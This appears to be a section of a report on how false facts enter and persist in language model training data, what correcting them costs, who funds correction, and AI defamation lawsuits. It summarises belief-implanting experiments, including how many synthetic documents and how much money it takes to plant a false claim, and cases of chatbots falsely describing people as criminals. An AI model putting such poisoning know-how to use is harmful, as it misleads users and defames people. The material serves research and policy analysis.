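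### When the training text contradicts itself

A large corpus often contains both the false statement and the true one. How often each appears affects what a model learns, and so does whether the false statements agree with each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

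Krestnikov then compared the probability that a model gave to the correct solution with its total for all the wrong solutions that the error-writing program could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would give the correct solution 50%. Models with 86 million weights gave it 59.0% against random errors but only 48.8% against the consistent rule. The second figure is slightly low because the wrong solutions were shorter, and it rises to 49.3% when lengths are equal.

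In a similar test on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct solution won 54% to 57% of comparisons with random errors and 49% to 51% of comparisons with errors that followed a consistent rule. Models with fewer than 86 million weights showed no preference for the truth when trained on the main corpus.

Scattered errors are also less likely than a repeated error to become a model's top answer, an effect that Krestnikov's measure deliberately leaves out. If ten of 20 pages about a bridge correctly say that it opened in 1932 and the other ten each give a different wrong year, a model that copies frequencies will give 1932 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%, so its most likely answer is correct. If the other ten all say 1931, the two years are tied, and one more page saying 1931 puts that year ahead.

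A coordinated campaign avoids both disadvantages because its pages repeat the same claim, so it can succeed by outnumbering accurate pages. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. An honest mistake can have the same advantage if people copy it exactly, as they did with "vegetative electron microscopy".

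These are toy models, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. A maths corpus with two answers to every problem contains no authors, reputations or related facts, whereas a large model may have learned other things about the bridge that conflict with 1931. Even in these toy models, consistency didn't always protect errors. One false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, lost to the truth by 55.6% to 44.4%.

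It is also unclear why models have this preference. Krestnikov proposed that models favour the truth because it is simpler to describe than a collection of errors, but withdrew experiments that seemed to support this after the effect disappeared under a better measure. The point about frequency is the safest one to apply to large models because it doesn't depend on that explanation.

### Why a warning label does so little

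*Believe It or Not* offers little evidence that a large model gives less weight to text from a doubtful source. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents that supported a false claim, then tested whether it answered and acted as if the claim were true. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, to invented ones or to none at all made no clear difference.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer notice identified the false parts. Both notices weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false.

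This is discouraging for anyone who corrects a page by putting a banner above the original text, as a journal may do with a retracted paper. But a good fact-check also says what is true and explains why, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also used one document about the false claim for every ordinary web page, a far higher proportion than in an ordinary corpus.

Implanting a belief usually takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The researchers spent $16 to $80 generating 40,000 documents, depending on the model they used, so 10,000 would cost about $4 to $20. A developer could generate true documents for about the same price, provided somebody has already established the truth.

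Those documents should be varied. When researchers asked the model about the claim directly, paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as the same number of widely varied documents, but the varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim to something else. A developer who repeats one corrected page thousands of times may therefore fix the model's answers about the claim itself but leave related answers wrong.

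Larger models don't seem less susceptible to false documents. Across several model families with one billion to 72 billion weights, the larger models accepted the false claims at least as readily as the smaller ones.

### Training on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu also used their eight-card game about capitals to test whether a developer can undo false training. Before any correction, eight models preferred the planted capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. But in the game, the planted capital's share of card choices was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than in models trained on true statements.

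Tian and Rizoiu found that further training on text about other subjects did not remove false capitals from a model, though this would be the easiest remedy. The text left out the affected countries, and false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts.

They then trained the models on the true capitals. The results depended on how the false statements had first entered the training text.

In one design, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct tests, so anyone running an ordinary check would have concluded that the problem was solved. But in the game, they chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

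The corrected models' answers had become almost random. They answered yes to 50.1% of the questions where yes was correct and 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They hadn't gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards.

In the other design, the false statements appeared alongside true ones. This is closer to the web, where posting a lie doesn't remove the true pages. Correction brought the models' preference for the true capital to 98.8%, but their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. They sometimes did better and sometimes worse than clean models that had received the same correction.

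The 10.8% is a poor forecast for commercial models. It comes from three runs of one model, and the extra training can itself reduce accuracy. In similar tests, Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy after correction even if they had never seen the false capitals. Still, the result shows that direct questions are a weak test of whether a correction has worked, so developers should also test tasks that depend on the corrected fact.

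### The story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real falsehood, from Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, but only 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained each copy of a model on the posts, corrected versions of them, or unrelated text, then asked it to summarise or discuss the fires.

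| Training text | Answers that claimed arson arrests |
| --- | --- |
| The false posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones.

The researchers also asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. As training continued, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three among the copies trained on the false posts. But their replies still implied a large number, and wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86.

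Not all of those errors came from the posts. Copies trained on unrelated text produced 68 wrong results, and copies trained on the corrected posts still produced 48. None of the copies gave the figure of 24 at the end of training.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts taught the arson story. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 58.3% of responses when passages gave the correct number but said "arrests for arson", and in none when passages gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly. The test covered only one family of claims, but it suggests that an editor who changes 183 to 24 and leaves "arrested for arson" has missed the more persistent part of the error.

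### The price of each remedy

The most thorough remedy is to clean the corpus and train a new model from scratch, but few developers would do that for one error. They usually wait for the next model. Training an existing model further on recent text is much cheaper. Öncel and colleagues did this with six open models of one to eight billion weights, using text crawled after each model's cutoff and one machine with eight GPUs.

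The better of the two sets of text contained six billion tokens. Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on about 15 trillion, or 2,500 times as many. If cost rises in proportion to the amount of text, updating a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $4,000.

Öncel and colleagues found modest improvements on questions about events after the cutoff. Five of the six models did better, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average performance on 13 general tests hardly changed. The models that had trained on the most text for their size generally learned less from the update, so updates may work less well for small models that developers train for a very long time.

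The averages also don't show how many answers got worse. On true-or-false questions about later events, one model, OLMo 2 7B, changed 25.3% of its answers from wrong to right but 13.1% from right to wrong. Someone who cares about a single fact can't tell in advance which way the answer will change. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. Öncel and colleagues think that seeing old pages again helped the models keep what they knew, but it would also reinforce any errors still on those pages.

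A developer can target one error by training a model on documents about it. The documents are cheap, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* points out that each new set of facts needs another training run. Such narrow training can also harm unrelated abilities. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false claims about capital cities, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.39 percentage points. A copy trained on the true capitals lost almost as much, so most of the harm came from the narrow training rather than the falsehoods.

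Model editing changes a fact without a training run. A program finds the part of the weights that links a subject to a fact and changes it directly, for instance so that "the capital of France" leads to "Paris" instead of "Rome". This suits facts that fit into a short sentence. *Believe It or Not* reports poor results for more complicated claims, even with many extra edits, because it is hard to join separate sentences into one account this way. The bushfire correction would be difficult because it has to separate two numbers and explain the legal difference between them.

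Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, and models readily use facts supplied with a question. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested a model with eight billion weights and found that when the unaltered model's answers agreed with a supplied fact, they nearly always cited the prompt as its source. The researchers counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. But it helps people reading a correction, because they can check where it came from.

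But in tests reported in *Believe It or Not*, models often abandoned claims supplied in a prompt when another model argued against them over several turns, whereas they kept defending most claims learned in training. The supplied claims were false, so the models had good reason to abandon them. Still, a model that learned a falsehood in training might likewise defend it against a retrieved correction.

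| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new model | The full cost of training | Old copies remain unless the developer removes them |
| Train further on new crawls | About 1/2,500 of the original text, for Llama 3.1 8B | May miss the error or add new ones |
| Train further on documents about one fact | $4 to $20 for 10,000 documents, plus the training run | Can harm other abilities |
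| Edit the stored fact | No training run | Works poorly for complicated claims |
| Retrieve the corrected page | 2.5 cents per search, at the price used earlier | The search may return an uncorrected copy |

At those prices, 800 searches cost as much as writing 10,000 documents at the higher rate, so retrieval is expensive for a common question that the chatbot would otherwise answer without searching. But the same search system serves every subject and picks up corrections sooner than training does. For an urgent error, it makes sense to start with retrieval and correct the corpus in time for the next model.

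### Errors that return in AI-written text

A corrected error can also come back, because AI systems now write articles that other AI systems read. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four commercial models and 12 pairs of true and false claims. In each round, two AI writers wrote short articles from a set of sources in which the false claim outnumbered the true one three to one. In one version, the writers also received the articles from the previous round, and in the other they received more outside material instead.

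After five rounds, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the sources included earlier articles, compared with 85 when they didn't. But the number that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. The writers had often turned a plain assertion into a report of what other people said. A second AI judge gave different totals but found changes in the same directions.

The high totals mostly reflect how much false material Liu supplied, and a difference of seven articles is small. The models' weights did not change during the experiment, so it shows how errors spread through sources, not through training. But if articles like these entered a training corpus, their cautious wording might offer little protection, since even the explicit warnings in *Believe It or Not* achieved little.

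Liu also tried removing the false detail from the earlier articles before the next writer saw them. In one case, the false detail was that a NASA briefing took place in Houston, when it was in Washington. Liu replaced the phrase "place the event in Houston" with "place it in one location", but the next article named Houston again because other sources still did.

Across the 12 claims, the false version appeared without a rebuttal in 35 of 48 new articles when the detail stayed in and in 36 of 48 when Liu removed it. The edits changed fewer than half of the earlier articles, so the test could have missed a small benefit. But cleaning up the AI-written copies will probably achieve little while the sources that supplied the error are still online.

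## Who bears the cost of correction today?

Keeping an error out of future models usually means correcting the public pages that repeat it, and volunteers do most of that work. The table gives rough amounts for the groups whose costs we can estimate. It values unpaid time at $30 an hour, the wage we assumed earlier for Thomas Germain's hot-dog page.

| Who pays | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
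| English Wikipedia's active editors | $60 million a year in unpaid time | Writing, discussion and repair |
| People who rate notes on X | $25 million in unpaid time, September 2025 to March 2026 | Deciding which notes appear |
| The Wikimedia Foundation | $190 million, July 2024 to June 2025 | Servers, software, staff and grants |
| 141 fact-checking organisations | About $51 million in 2025 | All their work |
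| Customers of Wikimedia Enterprise | $8.3 million, July 2024 to June 2025 | Fast access to Wikipedia's content |

Only part of each amount pays for correcting falsehoods. Search engines and AI developers are missing because they publish little about what they spend on accuracy, and nobody adds up what false claims cost the people they describe.

### Unpaid work

The $60 million figure is based on the same assumption as before, that English Wikipedia's 40,000 active editors average an hour a week. The total for all languages must be higher. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Form 990*, the tax return that US charities file, estimates that 265,188 people volunteer on its projects.

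The figure for X comes from the R Street Institute's counts, which imply about 34 million ratings in those months. R Street assumed that each rating takes 90 seconds. If it takes 30 seconds, the raters' time is worth about $8 million.

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, relies on volunteers to moderate what people post. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) used moderators' private activity logs to estimate that together they worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At the going rate for paid moderation, that work would have cost $3.4 million a year. The estimate is old and a minimum, and much of the work presumably dealt with spam and abuse rather than false statements.

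Reddit is a business, so its moderators were saving it money. Reeves and colleagues note that most of this work is invisible to other users. On Wikipedia, by contrast, anyone can see the work and join in.

### The Wikimedia Foundation and its donors

Donors provided $187.6 million of the Foundation's $205.4 million revenue in the year to June 2025. The Foundation spent $85.8 million on technology and $60.4 million on support for volunteers, which includes grants, legal work and safety. Fundraising cost about 12 cents for every dollar contributed.

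Little of this money pays anyone to correct an article. NabuKudurru (2026) calculates in *A Layup Easy Proposal for Wikimedia at 25*, an opinion piece for The Signpost, that grants to the community make up about 15% of spending, and only some of that pays for people's time. NabuKudurru proposes raising grants to 25% of spending. The extra $20 million or so could employ 266 people full-time at the average US salary, about a quarter of the unpaid work that English Wikipedia's editors may already do, which is equivalent to 1,000 full-time jobs.

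Some early readers of the proposal worried that money would attract people with the wrong motives. One commenter wanted the Foundation to hire staff to build better tools instead. For correcting errors, tools seem like a better use of money, because programs such as RetractionBot, which flags citations of retracted papers, cost very little to run.

The Foundation has plenty of money. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that a December appeal to British readers, which cited rising hardware costs, drew complaints about how much the charity already owns. Its net assets in June 2025 were $296.6 million, enough for about 19 months of spending. That is a reasonable reserve for a charity that depends on donations, but the critics are right that it spends most of its money on things other than servers. Internet hosting costs about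 $4 million a year, half of what it spends on processing donations.

### What AI companies cost Wikipedia and what they pay

AI crawlers have added to those hosting costs. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's original statement that bandwidth for downloading images and other media had grown by 50%, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. The Foundation's slides, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, describe the increase more broadly, as a 50% rise in bandwidth since January 2024.

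Crawlers also strain the Foundation's servers more than readers do. People mostly read popular pages, which the Foundation copies to servers around the world, while crawlers also request obscure pages that have to come from its main data centres. According to Foundation staff in The Signpost, bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. The average bot page view therefore generates at least three times as much of this expensive traffic as the average human one.

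The cost of crawlers to the Wikimedia Foundation is still modest. If they had caused its hosting bill to grow by half, they would be adding about $1.3 million a year. That figure leaves out the engineers who block the worst crawlers. It also leaves out some of the equipment, because the Foundation owns its roughly 2,200 servers, as an engineer explains in Wikimedia's *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*.

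Companies can pay for faster and more reliable access to Wikipedia's content through Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. Its revenue rose 148% to $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, and it made a profit of $3.9 million. It had 13 commercial customers, including some on trials and some that paid in kind. Briefly's *Six more AI outfits sign for Wikimedia's fastest APIs* reports that the Foundation announced six more AI companies when Wikipedia turned 25 in January 2026.

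Wikimedia Enterprise's profit probably covers what crawlers add to the hosting bill, but it wouldn't pay for much correction. At $30 an hour, $3.9 million pays for about 128,000 hours of work, or 1% of the time editors would need to check every contradiction that CLAIRE, the Stanford error-finding system, might flag in English Wikipedia.

The Foundation caps Enterprise at 30% of its total revenue to avoid becoming dependent on large companies. If its other income stayed the same, Enterprise could grow to about $86 million, ten times its present size, before reaching the cap. For now, the cap matters less than the fact that anyone can still copy the text for free.

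Losing readers could cost the Wikimedia Foundation more than crawlers do, because many donors give after seeing an appeal on a page. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation calls the decline in page views and in visits from Google "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). If contributions fell by 8%, as visitor numbers did in 2025, it would lose $15 million a year, almost four times Wikimedia Enterprise's profit. As of June 2025, however, contributions had risen by 7% over the previous year.

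### Professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checks have no standard price. The journalist Jeff Yates spent three days checking a COVID-19 video, which comes to $720 at $30 an hour, excluding editing, software and office costs. Roughly $1,000 seems reasonable for a difficult check, and simple ones must cost much less.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, gives the best picture of who pays. Three-quarters of the organisations had budgets under $500,000. The table's $51 million total counts each organisation at the middle of its budget range, or at $1 million if its budget was that much or more. At $1,000 per check, that would pay for 51,000 checks a year if the organisations did nothing else. A single content farm posting two dozen articles a day publishes about 8,800 a year.

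Grants supplied an average of 46.2% of revenue. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied 34.3%, down from 45.5% in 2024. The averages for all the sources add up to 128%, which would happen if each one left out organisations that received nothing from that source. Meta's share of the whole field's income may therefore be smaller than 34.3%. Still, of the 85 organisations that answered a question about the programme, 37.7% got more than half their revenue from Meta.

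Under that programme, a fact-checker publishes an article and enters its address in a Meta interface, which links it to the false post. According to the Dhaka Tribune, Meta leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people and puts a link to the article underneath. If the author corrects the post, Meta lifts the restriction. This gives authors a reason to fix the public text, which a Community Note doesn't directly give them.

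Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. At the time it was funding more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, according to MPR News (2025). The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* counted nearly 160 participating projects, about a third of all active ones. This number is presumably higher because some organisations run several projects. Meta was also cutting its Indian partners' fees by between a third and a half for six months, according to The Wire's *Meta to slash fees of fact checking partners in India*, which cites a report in The Hindu.

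Meta's payments to fact-checkers were never large for a company of its size. Nieman Lab reported that Facebook paid the British charity Full Fact $171,800 for six months of 2019, and its generous estimate of Facebook's spending on US fact-checking that year was around $2 million. At $1,000 a check, $2 million would pay for five or six checks a day for the whole country.

Only 22.6% of the organisations in the survey called their finances sustainable, and 38.3% had cut full-time staff during 2025. Fact-checkers also take personal and legal risks. About 65% reported harassment or threats, and a fifth faced lawsuits. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over an investigation.

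Most fact-checking projects have carried on. The *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 437 active ones, about 4% fewer than a year before. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, including Logically Facts, which had lost its income from Meta and TikTok.

AI developers get most of this work for free. Nearly all the organisations publish without a paywall, and 62.8% said they don't block AI crawlers. Only four organisations (2.9%) had a formal agreement with an AI company.

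### Platforms and their users

A platform that replaces fact-checkers with notes moves much of the cost of correction to its users. R Street counts 22.7 hours of rating for each visible human-written note on X. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $681, not including the writer's time. People rate notes in spare minutes that they might not otherwise have been paid for. Still, $681 is close enough to the price of a professional check that notes may not be cheap overall, though they are cheap for X.

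Platforms can also pay people who spread falsehoods. Nieman Lab describes a false claim, posted on Facebook in January 2025, that US immigration officers were offering $750 for each undocumented person reported to them. Fact-checkers debunked the post, and Facebook labelled it. Once Meta's US fact-checking programme ended, a page could earn a bonus from Meta for a similar post that spread widely, without the post being labelled. Meta would then be paying the page, while volunteers wrote the correction.

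Search engines pay staff to remove spam from their own results. The pages stay on the web, where crawlers can still collect them, so this spending does little to improve anyone else's training corpus.

### The people in the false claims

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a dentist lost her licence. She gains nothing from the chatbot, but she has the strongest reason to correct it. She can't see what other people ask, so to find the error she might ask each of six chatbots one question a month. At five minutes a question, that takes six hours a year, worth $180, and she could easily miss an answer that appears only when someone words the question differently.

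If a dentist finds that an AI system is repeating an error about her, she has to trace it to a page, persuade the page's owner to change it and then wait, or else complain to the AI company or sue. A patient who chose another dentist in the meantime won't tell her why. A company with a public relations department can pursue a correction far more easily than she can.

Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves, so someone who finds a falsehood in an article about herself would have to ask a volunteer to correct it. The delay can be harmful. The article on the politician Andrew Wilkinson, for example, carried an unverified insult in its introduction through the last weeks of an election campaign.

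### Why those who gain don't pay more

Economists call something a public good if people can use it without paying and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A corrected page is an example, because every AI developer can copy it, including those that paid nothing to correct it.

Suppose correcting a page costs c and is worth b to each of n developers. A developer acting alone will pay only if b is greater than c, but the correction is worth making for the developers as a group whenever n × b is greater than c.

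Suppose the $50 correction from the start of this report is worth $10 to each of 20 developers. Together they gain $200, four times the cost, but a developer that paid for the correction alone would spend $50 to gain $10. Suppose also that a developer can remove the error from its own copy of the web for $6.

| What one developer does | It pays | It gains | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects the public page alone | $50 | $10 | −$40 |
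| Corrects only its own copy | $6 | $10 | +$4 |
| Splits the public correction with the other 19 | $2.50 | $10 | +$7.50 |
| Waits for somebody else to correct the page | $0 | $10 | +$10 |

Every developer would be better off splitting the cost of a public correction than correcting its own copy, but each would do best if the others paid. Without an agreement, all 20 are likely to correct their own copies, spending $120 in total on a problem they could have solved once for $50. People who read the page would still see the falsehood. A private correction may also give a developer a small lead over its rivals, who would benefit from a public one.

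Fixing the problem with an agreement is harder than the example suggests, even with only 20 companies, because b is hard to measure. A developer can rarely tell which of millions of corrections improved its model, and most single corrections probably make no difference that it could detect. One very large developer might gain more than $50 from the correction, enough to justify paying for it alone, but it would rarely be able to tell.

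If b were only $1, the 20 developers would together gain $20 and wouldn't pay $50 even if they cooperated perfectly. The correction could still be worth making for the page's readers. If 10,000 of them each valued it at one cent, they would gain $100 in total, but nobody would collect a cent from each reader.

Volunteers further weaken the case for paying for corrections, because a developer that expects someone to fix Wikipedia for free gains very little by paying for the same work. The danger is that all developers reason this way while the number of volunteers falls.

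Wikimedia Enterprise avoids part of the problem by selling a fast and dependable supply of the text, which companies can't get without paying. The profit supports the free version. Donations and corporate gifts are voluntary, so people can benefit without contributing. *Mining the commons* argues that this mix of funding is too fragile to sustain Wikipedia and that large users should take on long-term obligations to fund it.

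### What developers already buy

Developers could fairly say they spend a lot on accuracy, but most of this spending leaves the public text unchanged. They filter their training data, buy licences and pay human raters to judge a model's answers so that further training can improve them.

| Spending | What it changes | Does it improve the public text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering or rewriting a corpus | The developer's copy | No |
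| Human raters | That developer's models | No |
| A licence for a site's content | The site's income | Only if the site spends the money on its text |
| Wikimedia Enterprise | The Foundation's income and the load on its servers | Indirectly, by supporting the site |
| X's program for writing notes | Notes beside public posts | Partly, since the posts keep their wording |

If a rater notices that a model has a date wrong, the developer can train the model to give the right one, but the page that supplied the wrong date stays online for the next crawler to collect. Publishing a filtered corpus, as FineWeb's makers did, saves other developers from repeating the work, but it doesn't change the original web pages either.

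Licensing deals can fund a site without paying the people who wrote its content. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers whose users had written the answers for free.

Private spending probably helps the public text indirectly. People now use chatbots to write articles and posts, so more accurate models should mean fewer new errors online, though this does not correct existing ones.

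The leading companies could very likely afford to do more. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion. Wikimedia Enterprise's entire income equals 0.06% of that. OpenAI has no profit to share, but a company that can raise enough money to cover $21 billion in losses could find a few million for the text it learns from if it had a reason to.

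### Do chatbots drive contributors away?

Unpaid contributors may also stop visiting a site if a chatbot can answer their questions. The evidence for this is much stronger for Stack Overflow than for Wikipedia. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that ChatGPT sharply reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow but had mixed effects on Wikipedia reading and small effects on Wikipedia editing.

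The difference makes sense because a chatbot immediately gives people with programming questions the answers they want, but its answers don't improve an article for a Wikipedia editor who wants to make it better.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined which questions Stack Overflow lost. The researchers had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 6.7%, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

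These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't show that people ask more hard questions than before. To use invented totals, if the site went from 100 questions a day to 20, basic questions would fall from 33 a day to about one, and advanced questions would also fall, from 15 to 11.

Basic questions declined mainly on subjects the site had already covered heavily, where a model had plenty of text to learn from. People still asked in public about newer subjects. For example, questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% of the total to 0.15%. This is somewhat reassuring, because a new subject with no public answers would be a data void.

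Reeves and colleagues measured changes in Wikipedia's discussion and policy work relative to article editing, so their method can't show whether article editing itself fell after ChatGPT's release. For example, the number of newcomers on article talk pages rose 43.5% relative to the number editing articles, which could mean that more newcomers joined discussions or that fewer edited articles.

The larger risk to Wikipedia may be that fewer readers will lead to fewer editors. Reeves and colleagues cite research by Wagner and Jiang that links how many people read Wikipedia with how many contribute. Nobody has shown that the number of active editors is falling in line with the number of visitors, but if it eventually fell by the same 8%, English Wikipedia would lose about 3,200 editors.

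Chatbots could also bring in new editors by making articles easier to write. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models and found that newcomers often struggled to make the output fit Wikipedia's rules because they lacked the experience. Experienced editors then have to check and repair the result, so new contributors can add to the experienced editors' work.

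The questions people no longer ask on Stack Overflow may matter for correction even where chatbots answer them well. Suppose a new version of Python makes an old public answer wrong. In the past, some of the learners who tried it would have complained on the page, and somebody would have posted a fix. Now many of them would paste the error message into a chatbot instead. Even if the chatbot solves their problem, the public answer stays wrong.

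## Could those who cause or profit from the errors be made to pay?

An AI company pays very little for a false answer unless a court or a regulator intervenes. Several people and businesses are now suing because chatbots wrongly described them as criminals or cheats. Other people want to charge developers for the public text they use, make speakers stake money on their claims, or pay people who find errors.

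### Suing over false answers

In late 2024, customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, began cancelling contracts because they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River sued Google for defamation. Its complaint lists $388,000 in cancelled contracts, and the company is seeking at least $110 million, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025).

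| Case | What the AI system falsely stated | Latest development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host had been accused of embezzlement | Dismissed, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | An activist was at the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled, August 2025 |
| Wolf River v. Google | The attorney general had sued the company | Sent back to state court, January 2026 |
| Two Munich publishers v. Google | The publishers were known for shady practices | Injunction against Google, May 2026 |
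| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist had been accused of sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | A former FBI operative was serving a life sentence | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

As of November 2025, no US case of this kind appeared to have reached a jury. Nina Brown, a media law specialist quoted in The Star, expects companies to settle any case they might lose, because a verdict could bring many more lawsuits. Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck by making him an adviser on its AI and didn't disclose whether it paid him. Other victims can't tell from a settlement like this how much they could recover for a false answer.

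Section 230 protects US platforms from liability for users' posts, but not for text that a company's own AI generates, according to the discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The harder question is fault. A public figure has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it might be, while a private person or business usually has to prove only carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's case against Google as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River probably counts as private and can document its losses.

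Public figures can try to prove recklessness by showing that the company ignored warnings. Starbuck complained publicly to Google in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that came after those letters. In Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the judge held that the letters could help his case. She also let him rely on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. At this stage she had to accept any allegation that might be true, so her ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

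James Keene, the former FBI operative, says he first complained to Google in May 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he is now also suing over new statements, including one from September 2026 that called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". If his account is right, the system produced other false statements about him even after one was stopped.

Google had also attributed Keene's life sentence to Wikipedia, but he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Wolf River likewise says that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit against it. Volunteers could not have prevented these errors by correcting web pages, because the AI systems apparently made them up.

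The Munich case matters more for falsehoods that an AI system picks up from public text. Google's AI summary had mixed up a publisher with other companies and included the claim that it lured customers into subscription traps. LG München I (2026), a regional court, treated the summary as Google's own statement. It required Google to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and held that anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. If higher courts agree, an AI company won't be able to defend itself just by pointing to a website that made the same claim. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google said it would appeal.

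### What a victim has to spend

The Munich publishers got their injunction less than four months after their lawyers first wrote to Google. Google must pay 80% of the court fees and of the publishers' legal fees, and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each new violation. The publishers didn't ask for damages in this case, so Google owes them nothing for lost business.

American cases are slower, and the victim normally pays legal fees as the case proceeds. *How Much Does a Defamation Lawsuit Cost?*, a price guide from the defamation firm Minc Law, gives $3,000 to $6,000 a month for a contested case, plus $30,000 to $60,000 if it goes to trial. Two years of fees plus a trial would therefore cost roughly $100,000 to $200,000, and a case against Google could easily cost more. Lawyers rarely take defamation cases for a share of the winnings, because the harm is hard to prove and large payouts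 are rare.

A dentist who lost five patients because of a false answer wouldn't spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to recover their fees. So the threat of being sued mainly protects victims with large, provable losses, or with enough money or backing to sue anyway.

Liability gives developers a reason to correct errors, but not necessarily in public. In the earlier example, a correction was worth $10 to a developer, which could fix the public page for $50 or its own copy for $6. If one in 10,000 such errors led to a $1 million settlement, the correction would be worth another $100, enough to justify fixing the public page. But the developer would still save $44 by fixing only its own copy. The person who planted the falsehood would pay nothing, so the cost ratio for the public text would stay the same.

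The main objection is that companies will suppress true statements to avoid lawsuits over false ones. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects AI search tools to become cautious and stop naming some businesses. If a company earns one cent from each answer about a local roofer, and one in a million leads to a $100,000 claim, the expected cost per answer is ten cents, so the company does better by not answering, even when the roofer does cheat customers. German businesses already use EU rules on online platforms to get critical reviews removed, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

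Making companies liable only after a warning would reduce this problem, since they could answer freely until someone objected. The victim would still have to find the error, and the company would still be tempted to delete anything that drew a complaint.

### The European right to correct personal data

Europeans can complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, which has $13 billion in revenue, that would be about $520 million.

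In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT got a person's date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Editing a model's weights can leave related answers wrong, but it works best on short facts such as a date of birth. The person mainly needed ChatGPT's answer to change, whether or not its weights did.

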